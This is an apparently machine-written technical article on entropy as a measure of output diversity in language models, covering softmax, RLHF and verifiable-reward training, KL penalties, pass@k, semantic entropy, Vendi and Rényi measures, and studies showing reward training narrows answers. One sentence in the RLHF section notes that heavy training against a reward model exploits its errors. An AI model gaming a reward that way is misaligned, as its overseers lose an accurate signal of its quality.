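# Entropy as a measure of the diversity that language models lose when trained on reward

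## Probability distributions over responses, and their entropy

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a given text, called the prompt. To produce a reply, software draws one continuation at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Developers then train most language models on reward, which means they score replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more probable. Because the probabilities must add up to one, other replies become less probable, and after enough of this training a model may return nearly the same reply every time.

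Shannon entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its outcomes. Shannon (1948) introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to work out how much information a telegraph line or a telephone channel can carry. Researchers who train language models now use it to track how much variety remains in a model's outputs.

### From scores to probabilities

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

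pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The four-response example is a prompt with only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, each one token long, with logits of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 4, 3, 2 and 1, which total 10, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the same amount to every logit would not change the probabilities, because it would multiply every exponential and their total by the same factor, which cancels. An exponential is never zero, so training can make a response extremely rare but cannot reduce its probability to zero.

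Sampling software usually divides every logit by a setting called the temperature, T, before applying the softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model gives them. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits and shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At T = 0.5 the probabilities in the four-response example become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, while at T = 2 they flatten to 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who compares the variety of two models has to use the same temperature for both.

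Most responses run to many tokens. The model produces them from left to right, and each new softmax depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as the basic factorisation of modern language models. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

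If response A had two tokens, with probability 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second given the first, A would have probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The final token of each response marks its end, so short and long responses belong to the same distribution.

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to language models. The state is the prompt together with the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself, which gives each action its probability. The paper also notes that a vocabulary of V tokens allows V to the power H sequences of length H. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰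 possible responses of ten tokens. The full distribution is too large to write out, so in practice every average over responses has to be estimated from samples.

### How post-training moves the probabilities

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, fits a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It outputs the name George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and the day of the week on which 2009 began.

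Post-training is what developers do after pretraining to make the model useful. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people collect prompts with good answers and training raises the probability of each answer, token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe set the pattern for early chat models, used about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's account, and the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million. At this stage the model learns by imitation, without any reward.

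Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People look at pairs of replies to one prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons, so that it can score any reply. The language model then generates replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the replies that scored well. The reward model only approximates what people want, and heavy training against its score ends up exploiting its errors. So developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model π₀, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. The objective is to maximise

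E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over responses from the policy and r is the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is defined exactly below. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this departure is penalized, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 were the first models to succeed with this method on a large scale. The KL penalty has become less common in this setting, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects turn it off entirely, which removes one of the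 constraints that keep the model close to its original distribution.

RLHF and RLVR usually score a response once, as a whole. The policy gradient converts those scores into changes to the weights. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y | x) R(y), a sum over all responses, where R(y) is the reward of response y. Its gradient ∇J is the direction in which to move the weights so that J rises fastest. Because ∇π equals π times ∇ log π, the gradient turns into an average over the policy's own samples:

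∇J = E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Moving the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes the response y more probable, and the reward sets the size and sign of the step. A developer can estimate the average step from a few responses.

The raw reward is a poor multiplier, though. If every response scores between 8 and 9, the formula raises the probability of whichever responses are sampled, even the mediocre ones. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes much of this noise without changing the average gradient, because probabilities always sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. If the baseline is the mean reward, the multiplier becomes the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than the policy's average. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of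 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight answers were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

Two algorithms recur throughout the literature, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO became prominent outside robotics because of its use in RLHF, and GRPO came from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project on mathematical reasoning. PPO estimates advantages with an extra network, the value function, which predicts the reward to expect from each point in a response. It also clips its objective, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further in the favoured direction once the ratio of that probability to its value at sampling time passes a set limit. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the value function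 with a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the mathematics problem, this division turns 0.75 and −0.25 into about 1.73 and −0.58.

### Several tries at one problem

Where a program can check answers, variety has a practical use, because a user can sample several responses and keep one that passes. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each sample has probability p of being right on a given problem, and the samples are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

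pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem with p = 0.1 has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 65%. For a set of problems, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) averages this expression over the problems. Averaging p first and then applying the formula would give the wrong result, as a made-up case with two problems shows. Before training, let p be 0.5 on the first problem and 0.05 on the second; pass@1 is 27.5% and pass@64 is about 98%. After training, let p be 0.9 and 0. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, but pass@64 has dropped to 50%, because no number of tries will solve the second problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports the whole curve, from k = 1 to k = 256, because the two ends can move in opposite directions.

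Nobody observes p directly. With n samples, c of them correct, the obvious course is to put c/n in its place, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that this consistently underestimates pass@k. The curve flattens as p grows, so a lucky sample raises the estimate by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The standard estimator avoids the trouble by asking how often k responses, taken without replacement from the n, would all be failures:

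1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Let p be 0.5 and both n and k be 2. The true pass@2 is 0.75. The obvious method gives 0, 0.75 or 1 according to whether none, one or both samples are right, and averages 0.625. The standard estimator gives 0, 1 or 1 and averages 0.75.

### Surprisal and entropy

To compute pass@k one needs a way of telling right answers from wrong. Entropy requires only the probabilities.

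It starts from the surprisal of a single outcome, which is −ln p. A certain outcome has a surprisal of zero, and the rarer the outcome, the larger the figure: in the four-response example A has 0.92 and D has 2.30. The logarithm makes surprisals add where probabilities multiply. Two independent events of probability 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a joint surprisal of 4.61, twice that of either alone. Entropy is the average surprisal, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

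H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the four-response example, the entropy is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.28. An outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 1.28 nats are 1.85 bits. All entropies below are in nats.

Shannon derived the formula from three requirements on any measure of choice or uncertainty. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. It should increase with the number of outcomes when they are all equally likely. And if a choice is broken down into successive steps, the measure for the whole choice should equal the measure for the first step plus those for the later steps, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that step. The only formula that meets all three requirements is −K Σ pᵢ log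 pᵢ, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit.

The requirement about successive steps constrains the formula most. In the four-response example, the choice can be made in two steps, first between the pair A-or-B, with probability 0.7, and the pair C-or-D, with probability 0.3, and then within the chosen pair. The first step has an entropy of 0.61, the choice between A and B has 0.68, and the choice between C and D has 0.64. Weighting the last two by the probabilities of their pairs gives a total of 0.61 + 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 1.28, the same as for a single choice among the four responses. A language model also builds a response in successive steps, choosing one token at a time. Shannon gave the theorem little weight, writing that it lent his definitions "a certain plausibility" but that their real justification would lie in their implications.

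Shannon's paper treats written English as the output of a process that picks each symbol with a probability that depends on the symbols before it. Shannon generated text such as "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer" by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous one. Entropy suits language models because they are the same kind of process, though each of their choices can depend on far more of the preceding text.

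Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. Its maximum for n outcomes is ln n, which it reaches when all are equally likely, and any change that brings two unequal probabilities closer together raises it. Entropy in nats is hard to picture, but its exponential is easier to interpret. The effective number of responses, exp(H), is the number of equally likely responses that would have the same entropy. For the example it is 3.6, slightly less than if there were four equally likely responses. Ecologists calculate an effective number of species in the same way. Shannon justified this interpretation for long messages by showing that a source with entropy H per symbol behaves, for most purposes, as though it had only exp(HN) possible messages of length N, all about equally likely.

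| Distribution over A, B, C, D | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| The example at temperature 2 | 0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16 | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| The example | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| The example at temperature 0.5 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 1.08 | 2.9 |
| Nearly certain | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

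In the example, A is four times as likely as D, but the entropy is only 0.11 below its maximum. Entropy changes slowly while several responses still have substantial probability, and drops fast once one response has almost all of it. Training on reward tends to move a distribution towards the bottom of the table, though rewarding only D would at first raise the entropy, as D's probability rose towards those of the other responses.

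### Comparing two distributions

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise a close relative of entropy. Let outcomes come from a distribution q, and let p be the distribution that somebody uses to predict them. The cross-entropy is the average surprisal that p assigns to outcomes from q:

H(q, p) = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

In training, q is the text to imitate and p is the model. Cross-entropy is smallest when p matches q, and even then it equals H(q), the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. Whatever exceeds that minimum is the KL divergence:

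KL(q ‖ p) = H(q, p) − H(q) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. If q is the four-response example and p is the uniform distribution, the cross-entropy is 1.39, the entropy is 1.28 and the divergence is 0.11. Swapping q and p changes the divergence to 0.12, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The RLHF penalty takes the policy as the first argument of the divergence, so it averages over responses that the policy produces. The penalty is large when the policy generates text that the reference model would almost never generate, and much smaller when the policy stops generating responses that the reference model would produce. If a policy started from the four-response example and moved all its probability onto A, its divergence from the starting distribution would be only 0.92, which is the surprisal of A. This would reduce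 the objective by 0.92β.

Suppose now that the reference is uniform, with probability 1/n for each of n outcomes. Then

KL(π ‖ uniform) = Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ + ln n = ln n − H(π)

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) works through the same identity in a more general setting. The numbers bear it out: the uniform, example and nearly certain distributions have divergences from uniform of 0, 0.11 and 1.22, in each case 1.39 minus the entropy. Substituting the identity into the training objective gives

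E[r] − β KL(π ‖ uniform) = E[r] + β H(π) − β ln n

The last term does not depend on the policy, so the same policy maximises both versions. Up to a constant, a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution is therefore the same as an entropy bonus, which is a reward for higher entropy.

This equivalence was known in reinforcement learning before the field began training language models. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) starts from the KL penalty and obtains the standard entropy bonus by making the reference distribution uniform. (Its "temperature" is the weight on the penalty, not the sampling temperature.) *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats maximising reward plus entropy as a special case of KL regularisation.

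Whether uniform behaviour is a sensible thing to pull towards is another matter. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls the choice less obvious where there are many possible actions, and for text the doubt is serious, since drawing uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens yields gibberish. With a real reference model in place of the uniform one, the penalty splits into two parts:

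−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + E[ln π₀(y | x)]

The ordinary RLHF penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for responses to which the reference model gives high probability, which keeps the text fluent. The penalty therefore already encourages some variety, and a project that removes it also loses that encouragement.

### Why entropy suits the purpose

Researchers could also measure variety by asking people how different a set of replies seems, or by counting the distinct replies in a sample. But human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and inconsistent, while the count depends on the sample size. Entropy requires no human judgement and is calculated from probabilities that the model already computes to generate text.

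Entropy is also easy to estimate because it is an average, so a sample of responses can stand in for the 10⁵⁰ that a real model could give. One adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sampled response, reverses the sign and takes the mean. If four draws from the example were A, A, B and D, the estimate would be (0.92 + 0.92 + 1.20 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.33, close to the true 1.28.

Entropy is also additive for independent choices. Suppose a model chooses one of the four responses as before and, independently, chooses a formal or casual style with equal probability. The style adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the entropy, for a total of 1.97, and the effective number doubles from 3.6 to 7.2. When the choices are not independent, the joint entropy is smaller than the sum. If D only appeared in the casual style, for example, knowing the response would provide some information about the style. Shannon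 proved both facts, which let researchers account for the variety of a long response piece by piece, provided they take the earlier pieces into account at each step.

Low entropy means that a model's continuations are predictable under its own probabilities, but they can still be wrong. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) observes that token entropy also measures the space needed to store text when a language model serves as a lossless compressor, since predictable text takes less. Entropy depends on which outcomes are counted as distinct. Two wordings of the same answer count as two responses unless someone groups them by meaning. During training, researchers often track entropy averaged over single tokens, which can differ considerably from the entropy of whole responses.

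## Entropy of tokens, of whole responses and of meanings

Researchers track the diversity of a language model's outputs by computing entropy over tokens, whole responses, or the answers that responses give. These entropies can move in opposite directions during training.

At position t of a response, the model has a next-token distribution that depends on the prompt x and the tokens so far. Its entropy is a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

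Hₜ = −Σ π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ln π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Per-token entropy is the average of Hₜ over the positions in sampled responses. Response entropy is a sum over every possible response y:

H(response) = −Σ π(y | x) ln π(y | x)

For answer entropy, one first adds up the probabilities of all responses that give the same answer or have the same meaning. If P(a) is the total for answer a, then

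H(answer) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

In the four-response example, suppose that A and B both conclude that the answer is 12, while C and D conclude that it is 15. The answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the answer entropy is 0.61, while the response entropy is still 1.28. The remaining 0.67 is the average entropy of the wording once the answer is fixed:

H(response) = H(answer) + H(response | answer)

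Answer entropy can therefore never exceed response entropy. Response entropy can fall because either term falls, so one cannot tell from the total alone whether the model has lost answers or only ways of phrasing them.

### The chain rule

Response entropy also breaks down by position. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. Given the text so far, the expected surprisal of the next token is Hₜ. Averaging over responses gives the chain rule:

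H(response) = E[ H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ ]

Here n is the length of each sampled response, including the token that marks its end. The rule holds exactly even when responses differ in length, because the model samples the end token like any other. The average must be taken over the policy's own responses. On text from another source, the same sum would measure the model's uncertainty about that text instead.

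The earlier two-step calculation for the four responses follows this rule. If each response has two tokens, with A and B sharing one first token and C and D sharing another, the entropies at each token of a response add up to 0.61 + 0.68 = 1.29 with probability 0.7 and 0.61 + 0.64 = 1.25 with probability 0.3. The average of these sums, weighted by probability, is 1.28.

### When length changes

Training software usually logs the average over positions, which here is 0.64, instead of the sum. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that surprisal grows roughly in proportion to length, so without dividing by length, long responses contribute more to the entropy than short ones. They add that dividing by length assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is true only for some tasks. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) also divides by each response's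 length to obtain a "branching factor", the effective number of options at each step.

The average entropy per token is misleading when training changes the length of responses. Suppose a model's responses have 100 tokens with 0.5 nats each before training, for a response entropy of 50 nats, and 400 tokens with 0.2 nats each afterwards, for a response entropy of 80 nats. The logged average has fallen by 60% while the response entropy has risen by 60%. Or suppose a model learns to copy a 100-token question word for word before a 100-token reply. The copied tokens are nearly certain, so the average nearly halves, although each reply is as likely as it was before.

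Shorter responses cause the opposite error. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model was trained on a puzzle about increasing sequences of numbers. When only the final answer earned reward, its responses soon became much shorter and its per-token entropy dropped sharply. Since the responses had fewer tokens and less entropy per token, the entropy of whole responses must have fallen by a larger factor than per-token entropy. Adding a reward for the response's format kept both length and entropy higher, but accuracy was similar with and without it.

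Average entropy per token can be computed in more than one way, so two projects could log different figures for identical models. If one response has 10 tokens with 1 nat each and another has 1,000 tokens with 0.1 nats each, averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.55 nats, while pooling all 1,010 tokens gives 0.11.

### A thousand wordings, and one decisive word

A model that always expresses the same idea, using one of a thousand equally likely wordings, has a response entropy of ln 1000 = 6.91 and an answer entropy of zero. If a model instead starts with "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and that first word determines the rest of the response, its response entropy is only ln 2 = 0.69, but all of it comes from differences in the answer.

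| Model | Per-token entropy | Response entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand wordings of one idea, 100 tokens | 0.069 | 6.91 | 0 |
| The same, after a copied question of 100 tokens | 0.035 | 6.91 | 0 |
| One early word decides everything, 100 tokens | 0.007 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The yes-or-no model is the only one in the table that ever gives two different answers, but it has the lowest per-token entropy, so somebody watching a training log would conclude that it had collapsed.

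The chain rule can be refined to show where the difference lies. Let Iₜ be the average amount by which learning token t reduces the entropy of the final answer, given the tokens before it. Since the complete response determines the answer, these reductions add up to the whole answer entropy:

H(answer) = E[ I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ ]

Each Iₜ is at most Hₜ, and the rest of Hₜ is uncertainty about wording. In the thousand-wordings model, every Iₜ is zero. In the yes-or-no model, I₁ is 0.69 and the rest are zero. Token entropy can therefore increase while answer entropy decreases, if more of the uncertainty at each step concerns wording or alternative routes to the same answer.

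In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for individual tokens that decide GPT-3.5's final answer. They had the model write one response, then went back to each position, substituted every other reasonably probable token, and sampled new continuations from there. Another model extracted the final answers, and a statistical test located sudden changes in their distribution. In one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where the distribution abruptly shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. The decisive tokens included punctuation marks as well as more obvious ones, such as the year after "The current year is", which determines whether the British head of state is Queen Elizabeth or King Charles. Once a response reaches its final answer, the preceding text makes the answer's tokens almost certain,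 so their entropy gives little indication of how many different answers the model might have reached.

### Grouping responses by meaning

Computing answer entropy requires deciding which responses count as the same answer. In mathematics, a program can extract the final answers and compare them. For ordinary prose, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which groups responses by meaning. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these are treated as three separate outcomes. Merging the two Paris responses gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

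The procedure starts by sampling several responses to a prompt. A smaller language model then checks pairs of them for entailment, which means that one response can be inferred from the other. Two responses go into the same group if each entails the other. The check includes the question, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own. The last step adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy of the totals. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand, the entailment check was right for 92.7% of them on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

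The original formula for the last step is doubtful because it averages the surprisals of the distinct groups equally, whereas entropy weights each group by its probability. For the Paris example, it would give (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20 instead of 0.33. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) raises this objection. The objection does not affect the definition of semantic entropy, which one can apply directly by weighting the groups by their probabilities.

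Semantic entropy was designed to detect unreliable answers, and the evidence that it measures something useful comes from tests of how well it does so. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten responses per question across 30 combinations of models and tasks. They measured how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The result was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The method cannot detect consistent mistakes, because semantic entropy is zero when a model always gives the same wrong answer.

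The grouping can also be too fine or too coarse. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television service was launched and answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The entailment check put these answers in separate groups, so the semantic entropy was high even though they agreed. Long passages are even harder to group, because two biographies may share most of their facts but order them differently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long passages into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

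Grouping by final answer has the opposite problem, because it counts two proofs that use different ideas but reach the same number as one outcome. A model could therefore lose every method but one without any change in answer entropy. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment check with distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Someone still has to decide how far apart two responses must be to count as different.

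### Token entropy up, answer entropy down

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy and answer entropy on the same responses in *The Invisible Leash?*. They compared five reasoning models before and after training with verifiable rewards. Each model answered every question in five mathematics benchmarks 32 times, at temperature 0.6, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. To measure token entropy, they ran each response through the model again and used the full next-token distribution at every position. To measure answer entropy, they extracted the final answers and counted how often each occurred among the 32. The table gives averages over the benchmarks before and after training.

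| Trained model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
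| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Answer entropy fell in all five models and on every benchmark. Token entropy fell in three models but rose in ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B, even though their answer entropy fell by roughly half or more. Token entropy also doesn't rank models correctly. AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same model, but Skywork ended with lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) and higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). That ordering held on all five benchmarks.

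The entropy of a whole response also depends on its length. Multiplying average token entropy by average length gives only a rough estimate, because length and entropy vary together from response to response. For ProRL the product falls from about 4,600 nats to 3,400, because the responses became much shorter, while for DAPO-32B it rises from about 260 to 1,450. These estimates suggest that after training, DAPO-32B had far more possible responses but far fewer answers, while ProRL had fewer of both despite its higher token entropy.

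For a question with one correct answer, much of this fall in answer entropy is desirable. A model that used to scatter its attempts over many wrong answers now gives the right one more often, as the accuracy figures show. But answer entropy also falls when a model repeats the same wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) computed answer entropy from 256 responses per question for two small Qwen models, and found that it fell at every level of difficulty after training. At the hardest level, which included questions that the original model almost never solved, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer.

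To find the harmful part of the lost diversity, Wu and colleagues checked which questions each model could solve at all. They gave the original and the trained model the same number of attempts, up to 8,192 per question in mathematics, and recorded whether at least one passed the checker. The first version of ProRL-1.5B could still solve 2,400 of the questions its original could solve, but it lost 163 and gained only 36 that the original couldn't solve. The second version lost 175 and gained 48. The larger models changed less, but all eight trained models, including one that works with images, lost more questions than they gained.

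The number of attempts can determine which model appears better. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the instances at the first attempt, against 12% for the original model, but both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt, against 4% for the original, but only 30% within 1,024 attempts, against 40%. ProRL kept its lead on a version of graph colouring with 20 vertices, where it solved 88% at the first attempt and all of them within eight, while the original solved none at the first attempt and 90% within 4,096.

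A model may still be able to solve a question that it failed 8,192 times, since that many failures show only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. Some questions will therefore change between solved and unsolved by luck. But if training had left the chances of success unchanged, luck would have produced about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 163 losses against 36 gains. A more serious weakness is that most of the checkers examine only the final answer. Over thousands of attempts, a correct guess with faulty reasoning becomes likely, especially for a model whose answers vary widely.

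Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000 problems, once by imitation of worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning with the DAPO algorithm. On a benchmark of science problems, the DAPO version solved 40.8% with one attempt per problem, and the version trained by imitation solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO version solved 55.2% and the imitation version 66.9%. The imitation version had no net loss on any of six benchmarks, while the DAPO version had a net loss on four. Further training on these problems therefore does not inevitably reduce coverage. In a separate run, they followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO training, and its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

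### Degrees of similarity

Answer entropy treats two responses as either identical or entirely different. Many responses fall in between, such as two stories with the same plot and different endings. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the effective number to such cases. One takes n sampled responses and a similarity function that returns 1 for identical responses and 0 for completely unlike ones. The similarities of all pairs form an n-by-n table, the matrix K. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n measure how much of the sample lies along each of several independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to one, provided the similarity function meets a technical condition (it must be positive semidefinite), so one can take their entropy as if they were probabilities:

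Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 when s = 0, about 1.75 when s = 0.5, about 1.22 when s = 0.9, and 1 when the responses are identical. For n responses, it ranges from 1 to n. If the similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the sample. If ten draws from the four-response example gave four As, three Bs, two Cs and one D, their Vendi score would be 3.6, the same as exp(H).

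A simpler and more common measure is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of responses, but it levels off as the number of kinds of response grows. If a sample contains m completely different kinds in equal numbers, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.50 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. The Vendi scores for the same samples are 2, 4 and 8. The average also ignores whether features vary together. Suppose four stories differ in setting (a hotel or a spaceship) and in ending (happy or sad), and each shared feature adds 0.5 to the similarity of a pair. In one set, both hotel stories end happily and both spaceship stories end sadly. In another, all four combinations occur. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.0 for the set with two kinds of story and 2.8 for the set with four.

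The score depends on the similarity function. A thousand wordings of one idea would score high if the function compares vocabulary, but low if it compares topics. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, since unrelated pieces of nonsense would score close to n. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the calculation generally takes time proportional to the cube of the number of responses, which is manageable for 32 responses but a serious problem for 100,000.

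### Equal entropies, different tails

Even once the outcomes are defined, one number cannot describe a whole distribution. Suppose one model has ten equally likely answers, while another gives one answer half the time and each of 25 others with probability 0.02. Both have an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and so an effective number of 10. A user who asks three times will see on average about 2.7 different answers from the first model and 2.3 from the second. After a hundred requests, the averages are 10 and about 23.

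Rényi entropy, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, adds a setting that controls how much rare outcomes count. Its exponential is called the Hill number, which for order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

and the Rényi entropy is ln D_q. At q = 1 the formula breaks down, because the exponent would require division by zero, but as q approaches 1, D_q approaches exp(H), the effective number from Shannon entropy. Raising a probability to a power above 1 shrinks small probabilities more than large ones, so a higher order gives rare outcomes less weight.

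| Order q | What D_q is | Ten equal answers | One common, 25 rare | Four-response example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of possible outcomes | 10 | 26 | 4 |
| 1 | exp(H) | 10 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 divided by the chance that two draws agree | 10 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Infinity | 1 divided by the largest probability | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |

When all outcomes are equally likely, every order q gives the same result. The more uneven the distribution, the faster the numbers fall as q rises, so a few orders together describe its shape better than any single order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to graded similarity by applying the formula to the eigenvalues instead of the probabilities.

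The choice of order depends on how the model will be used. If users take a single response, the most likely answers matter most, and order 2 or higher describes them well. If a program will check thousands of attempts, success may depend on answers with tiny probabilities, which have more weight at low orders. Order 0 is useless for a language model because it depends only on how many responses have nonzero probability. The softmax gives every response some probability, so training doesn't change that number.

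### Estimating entropy from samples

One way to estimate response entropy is to average the surprisals of sampled responses, as described earlier. Another, based on the chain rule, is to compute the exact entropy Hₜ of the full next-token distribution at each position of a sampled response and add up these entropies. Both methods give the right result on average, but the sum of exact entropies varies less from sample to sample. In the two-token version of the example, the surprisal of a response ranges from 0.92 to 2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.43, while the sum of exact entropies is always 1.29 or 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.02. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses the same technique for KL divergence and shows that it reduces the variance there too.

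The exact method needs the probability of every possible token, perhaps 100,000 of them, at every position. Developers have these probabilities while training their own models, but companies that sell access to a model often return only a few of them, or none. The distribution in the calculation should also match the one that generated the text. If software samples at temperature 0.6 and the calculation uses temperature 1, the result is not the entropy at either temperature.

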